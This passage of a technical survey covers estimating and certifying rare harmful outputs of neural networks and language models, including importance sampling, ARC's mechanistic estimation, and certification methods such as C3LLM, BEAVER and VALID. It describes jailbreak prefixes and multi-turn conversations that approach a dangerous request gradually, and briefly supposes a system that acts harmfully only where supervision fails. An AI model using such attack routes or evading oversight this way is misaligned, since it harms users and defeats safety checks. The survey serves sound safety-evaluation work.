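| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes may account for some of the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give one on 63% of requests. Estimating the rate of very rare failures therefore requires a judge whose false alarms are rarer than the failures.

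Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers per request. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise stays close to the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights.

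They compared their estimates with the shares of harmful answers among the 10,000, leaving out requests for which plain sampling had found none. For Olmo-3-7B, this excluded 82% of the requests. The exclusion also distorts the comparison for rare failures. If p is 10⁻⁵, plain sampling finds a harmful answer only about one time in ten, and when it does, the observed share is at least ten times too high. The results are good evidence that the estimates are accurate for probabilities near 10⁻³, but they provide little evidence about the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹².

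Rewording a request could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. One paraphrase with the same meaning as the original request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risks among the rest, with good results. This was easier than predicting risks for new requests, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

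Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026). They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. Training needs only a signal that indicates which changes make the event more likely, not examples of the event. They tried this on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens.

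For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. With 128 samples from the trained copy of GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of 16 of the reference value. At a billion queries a day, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ would then be compatible with anything from about one failure every two days to 160 a day. This is far more informative than a test of a million queries that finds no failures, but it may not be enough to decide whether to release a model.

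### Forecasts from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test instead of searching for rare failures. For each query in the test, they measure the probability, however small, that the model gives a harmful answer. They then predict the highest such probability among many more queries.

The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has multiplied the exponent by 2/3, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. Extreme value theory predicts this pattern for a broad class of distributions. Jones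 and colleagues fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

One test of power-law forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, that share was 86%. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law.

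Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model. A smaller experiment sampled many answers to each query and checked them for useful information. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

They also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one is 63%.

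The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to the billion that a model might receive in a day would require six. The forecasts also assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries. Even if they do, the test may include none of the queries that matter most. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that produces a harmful answer half of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of this kind, and the other queries may give no hint of it.

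### Why a small estimate is not an upper bound

Importance sampling can miss failures in the same way. Suppose the controller in the sensor example also fails whenever z is below −4. This second failure has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times that of the first. A proposal centred on 5 would produce such a value about once in 10¹⁹ draws. Failures that are never drawn change neither the estimate nor its apparent variance, so a run of 1,000 draws will still give an estimate near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 8%.

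The formula is still correct on average, because a draw below −4 would have a weight of more than 10¹⁴ and make up for all the runs that missed it, but in practice nobody will ever see that draw. Multilevel splitting has the same weakness if the score doesn't show when an input is close to a failure. For example, a classifier with a planted backdoor may look perfectly safe until the trigger pattern is complete, so the search moves towards other failures.

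However, dividing an importance-sampling estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on p with 95% confidence, as with the counting program CountingProVe. This bound cannot show that a model is safe.

Several checks can reveal a missed failure, though none can rule one out:

- The average of all weights, including those of harmless draws, should be close to 1. In the sensor example it would usually be a few hundredths, because the draws miss most of the original distribution. This is a warning, but it does not show whether the missing part contains failures.
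- The effective sample size, which Yang and colleagues monitor during training, measures how many equally weighted draws would be as informative as the actual ones. A low value shows that a few draws dominate. A high value is weaker evidence, because it too depends only on draws that occurred.
- Different proposals, scores and starting points should give similar answers. Agreement means less if all of them rely on the same search signal.
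- The method should recover known probabilities, ideally of failures that another team has planted without saying where.
- Some ordinary draws from the original distribution should accompany the search. In the sensor example, 100,000 of them would reveal the second failure with a probability of 96%.

Angell and colleagues mix the original model into their proposal at every token, so the proposal can produce every answer the original can. But with an equal mixture, the weight of a 100-token answer can still be as high as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Drawing half of the complete answers from the original model would limit every weight to 2, but rare failures would then need almost as many samples as before.

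A proof about the network can turn the estimate into a bound. Suppose a strict verifier proves that the controller never fails unless z is above 5. Then no failing draw from the proposal can have a weight above 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the weighted draws. With 1,000 draws and an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, p is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ with 99% confidence. Plain sampling would need almost 10 million runs without a failure to establish the same limit. No existing verifier can supply such a proof for large language models.

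### Estimating without finding a failure

The most worrying failures may be those that are hard to find by any search. A system that intends to evade human supervision might act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will fail. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, argues for better estimates of low probabilities for this reason, since small benchmarks cannot measure such behaviour. The Alignment Project, the institute's fund of over £15 million, invites methods with or without sampling, including theoretically interesting ones that are too slow to use. It has supported work by Angell and colleagues and by ARC.

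ARC hopes to calculate the probability of a failure from the structure of a network, as one can for SHA-256. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, the example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. (That gives only about one occurrence of each, so a reliable figure would need more.)

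The calculation is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If one input in a billion has a feature that triggers all three at once, the true probability is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Each condition would still hold on about one input in a million, so sampling each condition separately would not reveal the error. The explanation of the network's structure has to account for such common causes.

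ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that suitable explanations always exist. For every network architecture there should be an estimation algorithm, and for every choice of weights an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights. Given the explanation, the algorithm should meet three conditions for every number N:

1. It takes about as much time as N runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is no larger than that of an average over N random runs.
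3. It is "mechanistic", which means that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

For example, suppose an algorithm has run a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and got 1 each time, but the network's structure gives a reason to expect 0 on average. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has no reason to extrapolate from those 100 inputs to the others. To estimate 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always returns 1.

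As stated, the principle would allow an explanation that contains the answer. In the final version, the algorithm must therefore answer randomly chosen questions about the network with the required accuracy on average. ARC also conjectures that a program monitoring the training process could build the explanation in about the time that training takes.

#### Results on random and trained networks

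The first results are mechanistic algorithms from ARC that match sampling in estimating the volume of an intersection of random half-spaces, the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* presents their common method. The algorithms are consistent with the #P-hardness of exact counting because they only approximate the answer and only need to work on typical random instances.

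In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026) reported results for networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Their algorithm starts from Gaussian inputs and calculates the means, variances and correlations of the units' outputs layer by layer, without running the network. If necessary, it also calculates higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. For example, if the input of a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34.

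They proved that for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm reaches a sufficiently small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, it needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when they had four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current program often takes longer to run than sampling.

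The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value exceeds a high threshold. For probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, the estimates had a relative error below 30% and took about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs would almost always have returned zero.

Trained networks are much harder because training can make particular high-order correlations important, and the algorithm ignores most high-order correlations. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, using an explanation that records the relevant correlations. The general case was still unsolved in May 2026. Wu and colleagues also list very deep networks and narrow ones as open problems, even with random weights. As a smaller test, ARC's *AlgZoo* collects models with 8 to 1,408 parameters.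 ARC believes it more or less fully understands those with up to 32 parameters, but larger ones, such as one with 432, remain unexplained.

#### Objections

Part of the conjecture is informal, because ARC has no definition of "mechanistic". It is also very ambitious. Wu and colleagues point out that, if it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The conjecture is less implausible than it may seem because the algorithm is given an explanation to help it. A fast deterministic algorithm that matched sampling on every circuit without an explanation would prove that P = BPP.

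The algorithm does not have to check that the explanation is true. ARC argues that this check is unnecessary because the program that produces the explanation has monitored the training. But a false explanation could lead to a wrong estimate without any warning, so the conjecture would not provide a sound verifier even if it is correct.

Matching the squared error of sampling also guarantees very little about rare events. If p is 10⁻⁹, always answering zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, while sampling with a million runs has an average squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. An algorithm could therefore meet the standard at that budget while ignoring the failure completely. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. The results on rare events in random networks are encouraging, but the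 principle does not require an algorithm to do far better on trained networks.

ARC ultimately wants to train models until the estimated probability of a catastrophe is acceptably small. This could prevent failures that never occur during ordinary training, but training can lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by producing a model whose failures the estimator misses. ARC therefore lists an estimator that stays accurate under this training as a separate part of its plan.

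## Bounds on harmful output from language models

Estimates of how often a language model gives a rare harmful answer come without proof. Several groups have instead computed bounds, some of which hold with certainty. Each bound covers only a narrow case, such as short answers to one prompt, prompts that researchers designed, or a single forbidden text.

### Why verifiers for small networks do not carry over

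Branch and bound splits a region of numerical inputs into boxes, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens, and no box of numbers corresponds to all the ways of asking the same question. Changing one word can reverse a prompt's meaning, so a small radius around the prompt doesn't separate harmless variations from important ones.

A language model's output is also random. The model gives some probability, however small, to almost every text, so the strict claim "this model never writes a harmful answer" is nearly always false. A useful guarantee therefore has to bound the probability of a harmful answer. Calculating that probability exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all harmful texts, which is infeasible because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10⁶⁶² texts of 128 tokens.

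Finally, checking the property requires a judge, meaning some way to decide whether a text is harmful. A program can check a collision-avoidance network by comparing a few numbers, but for text researchers use a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Most of the bounds below therefore concern answers that the judge flags, which may differ from the answers that are harmful.

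### Random prefixes and random conversations

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, assume that some prompt will always bring out a biased answer, so they bound how often this happens. Their method, LLMCert-B, uses sets of prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. It puts the same random prefix before both prompts, and a detector decides whether the two answers show bias. Each certificate uses 50 random prefixes to compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability of a biased pair.

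They certified nine models with up to three kinds of prefix. The first was 100 random tokens, which had little effect on most models. The second was a mix of altered versions of known jailbreaks, texts that get around a model's safety training. The third was a jailbreak with noise added to its numerical representation, which is possible only with open-weight models.

With the jailbreak mixtures, the average bounds over 250 sentences about professions were 58–78% for Mistral-7B, 33–56% for GPT-3.5, 4–20% for GPT-4 and 0–8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The detector flagged only 0.1% of GPT-4's responses when the main jailbreak was unmodified, so a benchmark that used only the unmodified jailbreak would have missed the problem. A refusal counts as unbiased, which explains some of the good results.

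Fifty samples are too few for a strong claim of safety, because the upper bound is 7.1% even if the detector flags nothing. At 95% confidence, about 12 of the 250 certificates for each model and type of prefix could be wrong.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply the same statistics to conversations, in which an attacker can approach a dangerous request through innocent-looking questions. Their method, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful requests about chemical and biological substances or cybercrime. For each request, language models write milder questions about a related person or book, and C3LLM keeps 100 of them. It then links questions with similar meanings in a graph and draws random conversations in several ways:

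- It picks questions at random and sometimes puts a jailbreak before one, with probability 20%.
- It follows a path through the graph that ends at a question close to the harmful request.
- It adapts to the model, tending to move closer to the harmful request after an answer and further away after a refusal.

For each certificate, C3LLM runs 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judges whether any reply reveals the dangerous information. The table shows the median 95% bounds on the probability that a conversation contains such a reply, across the 40 cybercrime requests. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe current models.

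| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Path ending near the request | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

The bounds depend heavily on how C3LLM samples conversations. Jailbreaks worked best on DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced more harmful output when the questions led gradually to the target. Wang and colleagues found that models often answered a question in the middle of a conversation after refusing it when it was asked alone, even if the other questions were barely related to it. Earlier turns could also make clear what the user wanted.

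Wang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks underestimate such risks. Their evidence is strong for single-question benchmarks. For Mistral Large, 151 of the 160 certified lower bounds on cybercrime were more than five percentage points above the rate in a single-question test. But only 38 were that far above the rate in a test with fixed conversations, and the other models had fewer such bounds. A good set of fixed conversations therefore revealed most of the risk, though without a confidence level.

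### Searching the tree of possible answers

For a single prompt, a verifier can compute bounds that hold with certainty. It treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. One run of the model on an unfinished answer gives the probability of every possible next token. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its branch.

Suppose a model writes exactly three tokens, each of them "a" or "b", and a text is harmful once it contains two b's in a row. The first token is "a" with probability 0.8. After an "a", the next token is "a" with probability 0.9, and after a "b", it is "a" with probability 0.7. The verifier always extends the most probable unfinished text:

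| Text extended | Proved harmful | Proved harmless | Undecided | Bounds on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty), then "a" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0–100% |
| "aa" | 0% | 72% | 28% | 0–28% |
| "b" | 6% | 72% | 22% | 6–28% |
| "ba" | 6% | 86% | 8% | 6–14% |
| "ab" | 8.4% | 91.6% | 0% | 8.4% |

Extending "aa" completes two harmless texts with a total probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Extending "b" produces "bb", which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% and is already harmful, so the verifier does not need to extend "bb". As in branch and bound on boxes, the user can stop at any step.

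Skipping the continuations of "bb" is valid only if the safety property is prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of an acceptable text is also acceptable. A ban on certain words is prefix-closed, but a safety property judged by meaning may not be, because an answer can quote a stereotype in one sentence and refute it in the next.

Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) apply this procedure to real models in *BEAVER*. To save memory, their program, also called BEAVER, drops very improbable branches but counts their probability as undecided, so the bounds remain correct. They tested 12 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters on four tasks, where a violation meant leaking an email address, writing insecure code, using stereotypes or using toxic language. BEAVER could run the model about 100 times per prompt and stopped early if the bounds were within one percentage point of each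 other.

They call a prompt risky if the lower bound shows that more than 10% of answers violate the property. The next table gives the share of risky prompts for four of the models, with the average number of runs in brackets.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Stereotypes | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% (11) | 44% (92) | 0% (48) | 0% (71) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59% (26) | 41% (87) | 61% (97) | 65% (76) |
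| Phi-4 | 57% (83) | 14% (99) | 0% (99) | 0% (99) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% (99) | 8% (99) | 3% (99) | 6% (99) |

The two zeros for stereotypes mean different things. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER needed only 48 runs on average, so the bounds must have met on at least half of the prompts. On those prompts, at most about 11% of answers violate the property. For Phi-4, BEAVER used up its runs on almost every prompt, so the zero means only that BEAVER did not prove a high risk. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.2-3B may look safe for the same reason.

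BEAVER also reportedly found 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with ten times as many runs, except on the email task, where the two were about equal. But the sampling method, like BEAVER, had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could only add up the probabilities of the different texts it had drawn. An ordinary statistical test would be a stronger baseline. At one token per run, a thousand runs produce about 31 answers of 32 tokens, and if seven of them violate the property, the violation probability is above 10% with 95% confidence.

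The upper bounds become impractical for long answers. The longest answers in these tests had 16 to 48 tokens, depending on the task. Suppose no next token has a probability above 0.9. Then no answer of 100 tokens has a probability above 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.0027%. Proving that at most 10% of answers are harmful would then require completing at least 34,000 harmless ones. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the number is about 5 × 10⁴⁵. The number of answers needed for random sampling doesn't depend on their length.

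Lower bounds are easier because once a short beginning is harmful, all of its continuations count as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harm directly. In the example with two tokens, this search would extend the empty text and then "b", proving in two runs that the probability of harm is at least 6%, without proving any text harmless.

In a real model, the search uses a harmful direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. It extends probable texts whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the lower bound is still correct.

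Experiments tested the method on Phi-4 and two Llama models. In one, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With 1,000 generated tokens and the model's standard randomness, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answer, which gave a range of 0 to 5.2% at 95% confidence. Together, the two results leave a range for the true probability whose upper end is more than 100,000 times its lower end.

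For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper bound, from sampling, was 26%. At a billion queries a day, the lower bound corresponds to one harmful answer in about 120 years. It proves that a harmful answer is possible, but not that it is a practical risk. The upper bound is high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 sampled answers.

These certificates also depend on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, so an operator who changes it needs a new certificate. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the bound for Llama 3.2 3B from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

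### A bound that covers every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that holds even if an attacker writes the prompt. Its method, VALID, is meant for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. Like randomised smoothing, VALID obtains the bound by changing the system instead of verifying an existing one.

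VALID adds a small "guide" model, trained only on texts about the permitted topic. The main model proposes an answer y to a prompt x. The guide computes G(y), the probability that it would write y itself, without seeing the prompt. If L(y|x) is the probability that the main model gives to the answer and N is the answer's length in tokens, VALID releases the answer only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

The constant k sets how strict the filter is. If an answer fails the filter, the main model generates another. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

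The bound follows directly from this rule. If y passes the filter, each attempt produces it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2ᵏᴺG(y). If it doesn't pass, the user never sees it. The probability that the system gives the answer y is therefore at most

T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

The prompt does not appear in this expression, so no jailbreak can raise the limit. If k = 5 and the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.001, the limit for one attempt is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.05, the formula gives a number above 1, so the theorem sets no limit.

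Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of the answers on the permitted topic. The limit was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic test answers. In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Without the filter, the main model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. The score fell to 66.7% when the filter was strict enough to keep the limit below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic test answer. It fell to 47.7% when the filter had to keep the limit below 10⁻¹⁰.

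Each limit applies to one exact text, but an attacker would usually accept any of many off-topic answers. The limits for all off-topic texts of N tokens add up to T × 2ᵏᴺ times the probability that the guide writes one of them. With k = 5 and N = 20, the factor 2ᵏᴺ is about 10³⁰, so the total is useful only if the guide goes off topic less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, a rate too low to confirm by sampling. Emde and colleagues call the total intractable and use the highest limit among their test answers instead.

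This affects their advice to deployers. For a service that receives ten requests per second and whose operator could tolerate one forbidden answer per year, they recommend limiting the probability of each answer on the forbidden list to about 10⁻⁹. That limit is right for a list with one entry, but with 1,000 entries it would allow up to about 300 forbidden answers a year.

The filter also doesn't check whether an answer on the permitted topic is correct or safe. The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so the filter can accept a reply that would suit another question but is absurd for the one asked. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot may answer "Once a year" when asked how often to shower.

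### The number of answers before an unsafe one

Some users give a model the same prompt repeatedly. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict how many answers it will take to get the first unsafe one. If each answer is independently unsafe with probability 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that the first unsafe answer is the 106th or later, so an ideal prediction for that prompt would be "at least 106".

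A regression model learns to make such predictions from the text of the prompt. Its predictions may be wrong, so Davidov and colleagues use conformal prediction to correct them on a separate set of prompts. However, many prompts produce no unsafe answer before the computing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and the method uses statistical techniques from such survival studies.

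However, the researchers can choose how to use the budget. They select prompts at random and test each one only up to the length the regression model predicts. They then weight each selected prompt by 1 divided by its probability of selection. They choose these probabilities to keep the average weight low, because large weights make the result unstable.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 1B, generating about 30 million completions from 99,442 sentence beginnings. A classifier labelled the toxic ones. The target was a 90% success rate, and the actual rate stayed close to that in repeated runs. Once calibrated, the regression model makes a prediction for a new prompt without running the language model. They suggest using low predictions to trigger stronger safety checks or set usage limits.

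As usual with conformal prediction, the 90% is an average over prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. The failures could all be among the prompts with high predictions, so an operator who relaxes the checks on those prompts has no guarantee for them. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts this way.

### Which bounds support a claim of safety

Like any lower bound on a violation probability, a lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because a low or zero value may only reflect a short search. A claim of safety needs either an upper bound on that probability or a lower bound on the number of answers before an unsafe one, which limits how soon harm occurs.

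| Method | What is random | What it bounds | Type of bound on harm | Largest or best-known models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMCert-B (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Prefix and answers | Probability of a biased set of answers | Lower and upper, 95% confidence | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| C3LLM (Wang and colleagues) | Conversation and answers | Probability that a conversation gives away dangerous information | Lower and upper, 95% confidence | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
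| BEAVER (Suresh and colleagues) | Answer to one prompt | Probability of a violation | Lower and upper, certain | Qwen3-30B |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Answer to one prompt | Probability of a harmful answer | Lower, certain | Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B |
| VALID (Emde and colleagues) | Answer to any prompt | Probability of one exact text | Upper, certain | Llama-3-8B |
| Time to unsafe answer (Davidov and colleagues) | Prompt and answers | Number of answers up to the first unsafe one | Upper (indirect), for about 90% of prompts | Llama 3.2 1B |

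None of these methods gives a low and certain upper bound on the total probability of all harmful answers to an arbitrary prompt. BEAVER comes closest, but only for short answers. The methods with certain bounds need the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. LLMCert-B and C3LLM need only the model's answers.

### Errors of the judge

A judge can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer and q the probability of a flagged one. If the judge misses a share β of the harmful answers and flags a share α of the harmless ones, then

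q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

The last term cannot be negative, so p is at most q/(1 − β). An upper bound on flagged answers must therefore be divided by 1 − β to give an upper bound on harmful ones. False alarms raise q, so a lower bound on flagged answers must be reduced. Even if the judge misses nothing, we can conclude only that p is at least (q − α)/(1 − α).

Chaudhary and colleagues compared their bias detector for the profession sentences with the majority judgment of three annotators on each of 490 pairs of answers. The detector agreed with the majority on 76% of the pairs. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% were biased according to the annotators, but it found only half of all biased pairs, so β is 50%. These figures imply that it flagged about 3% of the unbiased pairs.

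With these error rates, finding no flagged pair in 50 samples shows only that at most 14% of pairs are biased, rather than at most 7.1%. The range for GPT-4 widens from 4–20% to about 1–40%. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are probably too favourable to the models, but they also suspect that some apparent false alarms were in fact biased.

The correction assumes that β is the same for the tested model as for the answers that people checked. This assumption fails for Mistral-7B. The detector flagged at least 58% of its answers to prompts with jailbreak mixtures. If the detector had missed half of the biased answers, more than 100% of the answers would have been biased, so it can have missed at most 42%, presumably because crude bias is easier to detect.

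It is hard to show that β is low for a safe model. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to read about a million answers to find 100 harmful ones, including those that the judge missed. Researchers are more likely to measure β on jailbroken answers, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than rare failures in ordinary use.

Bounds that are certain have the same weakness, because only the arithmetic is certain. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a list of three software packages, and it flagged an answer that warned against hacking and then named a general networking tool. However, their method lists the flagged texts with their probabilities, so a person can read them and remove the false alarms from the lower bound. An upper bound is harder to correct, because someone would have to find the harmful texts that the judge missed.

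The judge's errors also affect the predictions by Davidov and colleagues, who treat the classifier's labels as correct. If the classifier misses half of the unsafe answers at random, a prediction of "at least 106" should be roughly halved. VALID needs no judge while it runs, but someone still has to decide which texts count as off topic.

### What a certificate tells a deployer

Few real users put a shuffled jailbreak before a question about a profession, so the 4–20% for GPT-4 is not the rate of biased answers in ordinary use. Without any prefix, the detector flagged 0.2% of the pairs.

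Chaudhary and colleagues recommend that deployers design their own distribution, with prompts from the intended field of use and prefixes that reflect the threats there. They also recommend replacing the detector if another one fits better, and suggest using the certificates to choose between models. Suresh and colleagues make a similar point about BEAVER's separate results for each task, since a company that wants a coding assistant may care little about a model's record on stereotypes.

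Such comparisons are valid only for the distribution used to compute the bounds. For requests about chemical and biological substances, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large had the same median bounds, 55–82%, when C3LLM used random questions with jailbreaks. When the conversations followed a path that ended near the harmful request, the bounds were 23–51% for DeepSeek-R1 and 43–72% for Mistral Large.

Wang and colleagues argue that a certificate covers a vast number of conversations, far more than a benchmark contains. They say a lower bound of 40% means that at least 40% of all possible conversations lead to a catastrophic answer. That would follow only if all conversations were equally likely, but random paths through a graph produce some sequences more often than others.

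Suresh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a test with 50 random jailbreak prefixes. Using BEAVER, they proved that Llama-3.2-3B was risky with 29 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 43–72% for the probability that a random prefix makes the model risky. They infer that 4.3 billion of 10 billion possible prefixes would be risky. But if some prefixes are more likely to be drawn than others, far fewer than 4.3 billion could account for the 43%.

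A lower bound over an artificial distribution still matters, because an attacker can draw from the same distribution, and the bound shows how few attempts are likely to be enough. In the median cybercrime certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 with adaptive questions, a random conversation reveals the harmful information with a probability of at least 19.5%. At that rate, an attacker who holds ten such conversations succeeds at least 89% of the time.

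An upper bound offers no comparable protection, because an attacker can use prompts outside the distribution. The 0–7% figure for Nova Premier does not apply to jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues did not include.

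## When real inputs differ from the assumed distribution

Every bound on the violation probability p holds for the distribution that the verifier assumed or sampled. The inputs in use may follow a different distribution, because roads freeze, cameras age and customers ask new questions. Let p′ be the violation probability in use. How far p′ can exceed p depends on how the distribution has changed.

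### How fast a bound weakens

If no input becomes more than B times as likely, then

p′ ≤ B × p,

because each violating input adds at most B times as much to the total as before. With p ≤ 10⁻⁴ and B = 1,000, the limit is 10%. The worst case occurs when the violating inputs all gain the full factor. This happens to the braking network on the road where a tenth of encounters fall into its flawed corner. B is 100 there, and the violation probability is 10% instead of 0.1%.

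A second inequality uses the total variation distance τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. A violation is such an event, so

p′ ≤ p + τ.

For the braking network on that road, τ is 10% − 0.1% = 9.9%, and the limit is again 10%.

More testing helps in the first case but not in the second. Suppose a developer wants p′ ≤ 1% and knows that B is at most 100. The developer then needs to certify p ≤ 0.01%, which takes about 46,000 clean samples at 99% confidence, compared with 459 for p ≤ 1%. But if the developer knows only that τ is at most 2%, no number of test samples can bring the limit on p′ below 2%. For example, 2% of the inputs in use might be of a kind that the assumed distribution never produces, which makes B infinite, and the network might fail on all of them.

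Both inequalities can be far too pessimistic. Take the controller that fails whenever a sensor's error z exceeds 5, where z follows a standard bell curve. If the sensor drifts so that the curve is centred on 0.1, the failure probability rises only from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. But τ is 4%, and B is infinite because the new density divided by the old one is exp(0.1z − 0.005), which has no upper limit. Combining the two ideas gives a better bound:

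p′ ≤ B × p + r,

where r is the probability, in use, of inputs that have become more than B times as likely. For B = 2 these are errors above about 7, so r is about 3 × 10⁻¹² and the limit is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷.

### What it takes to know B

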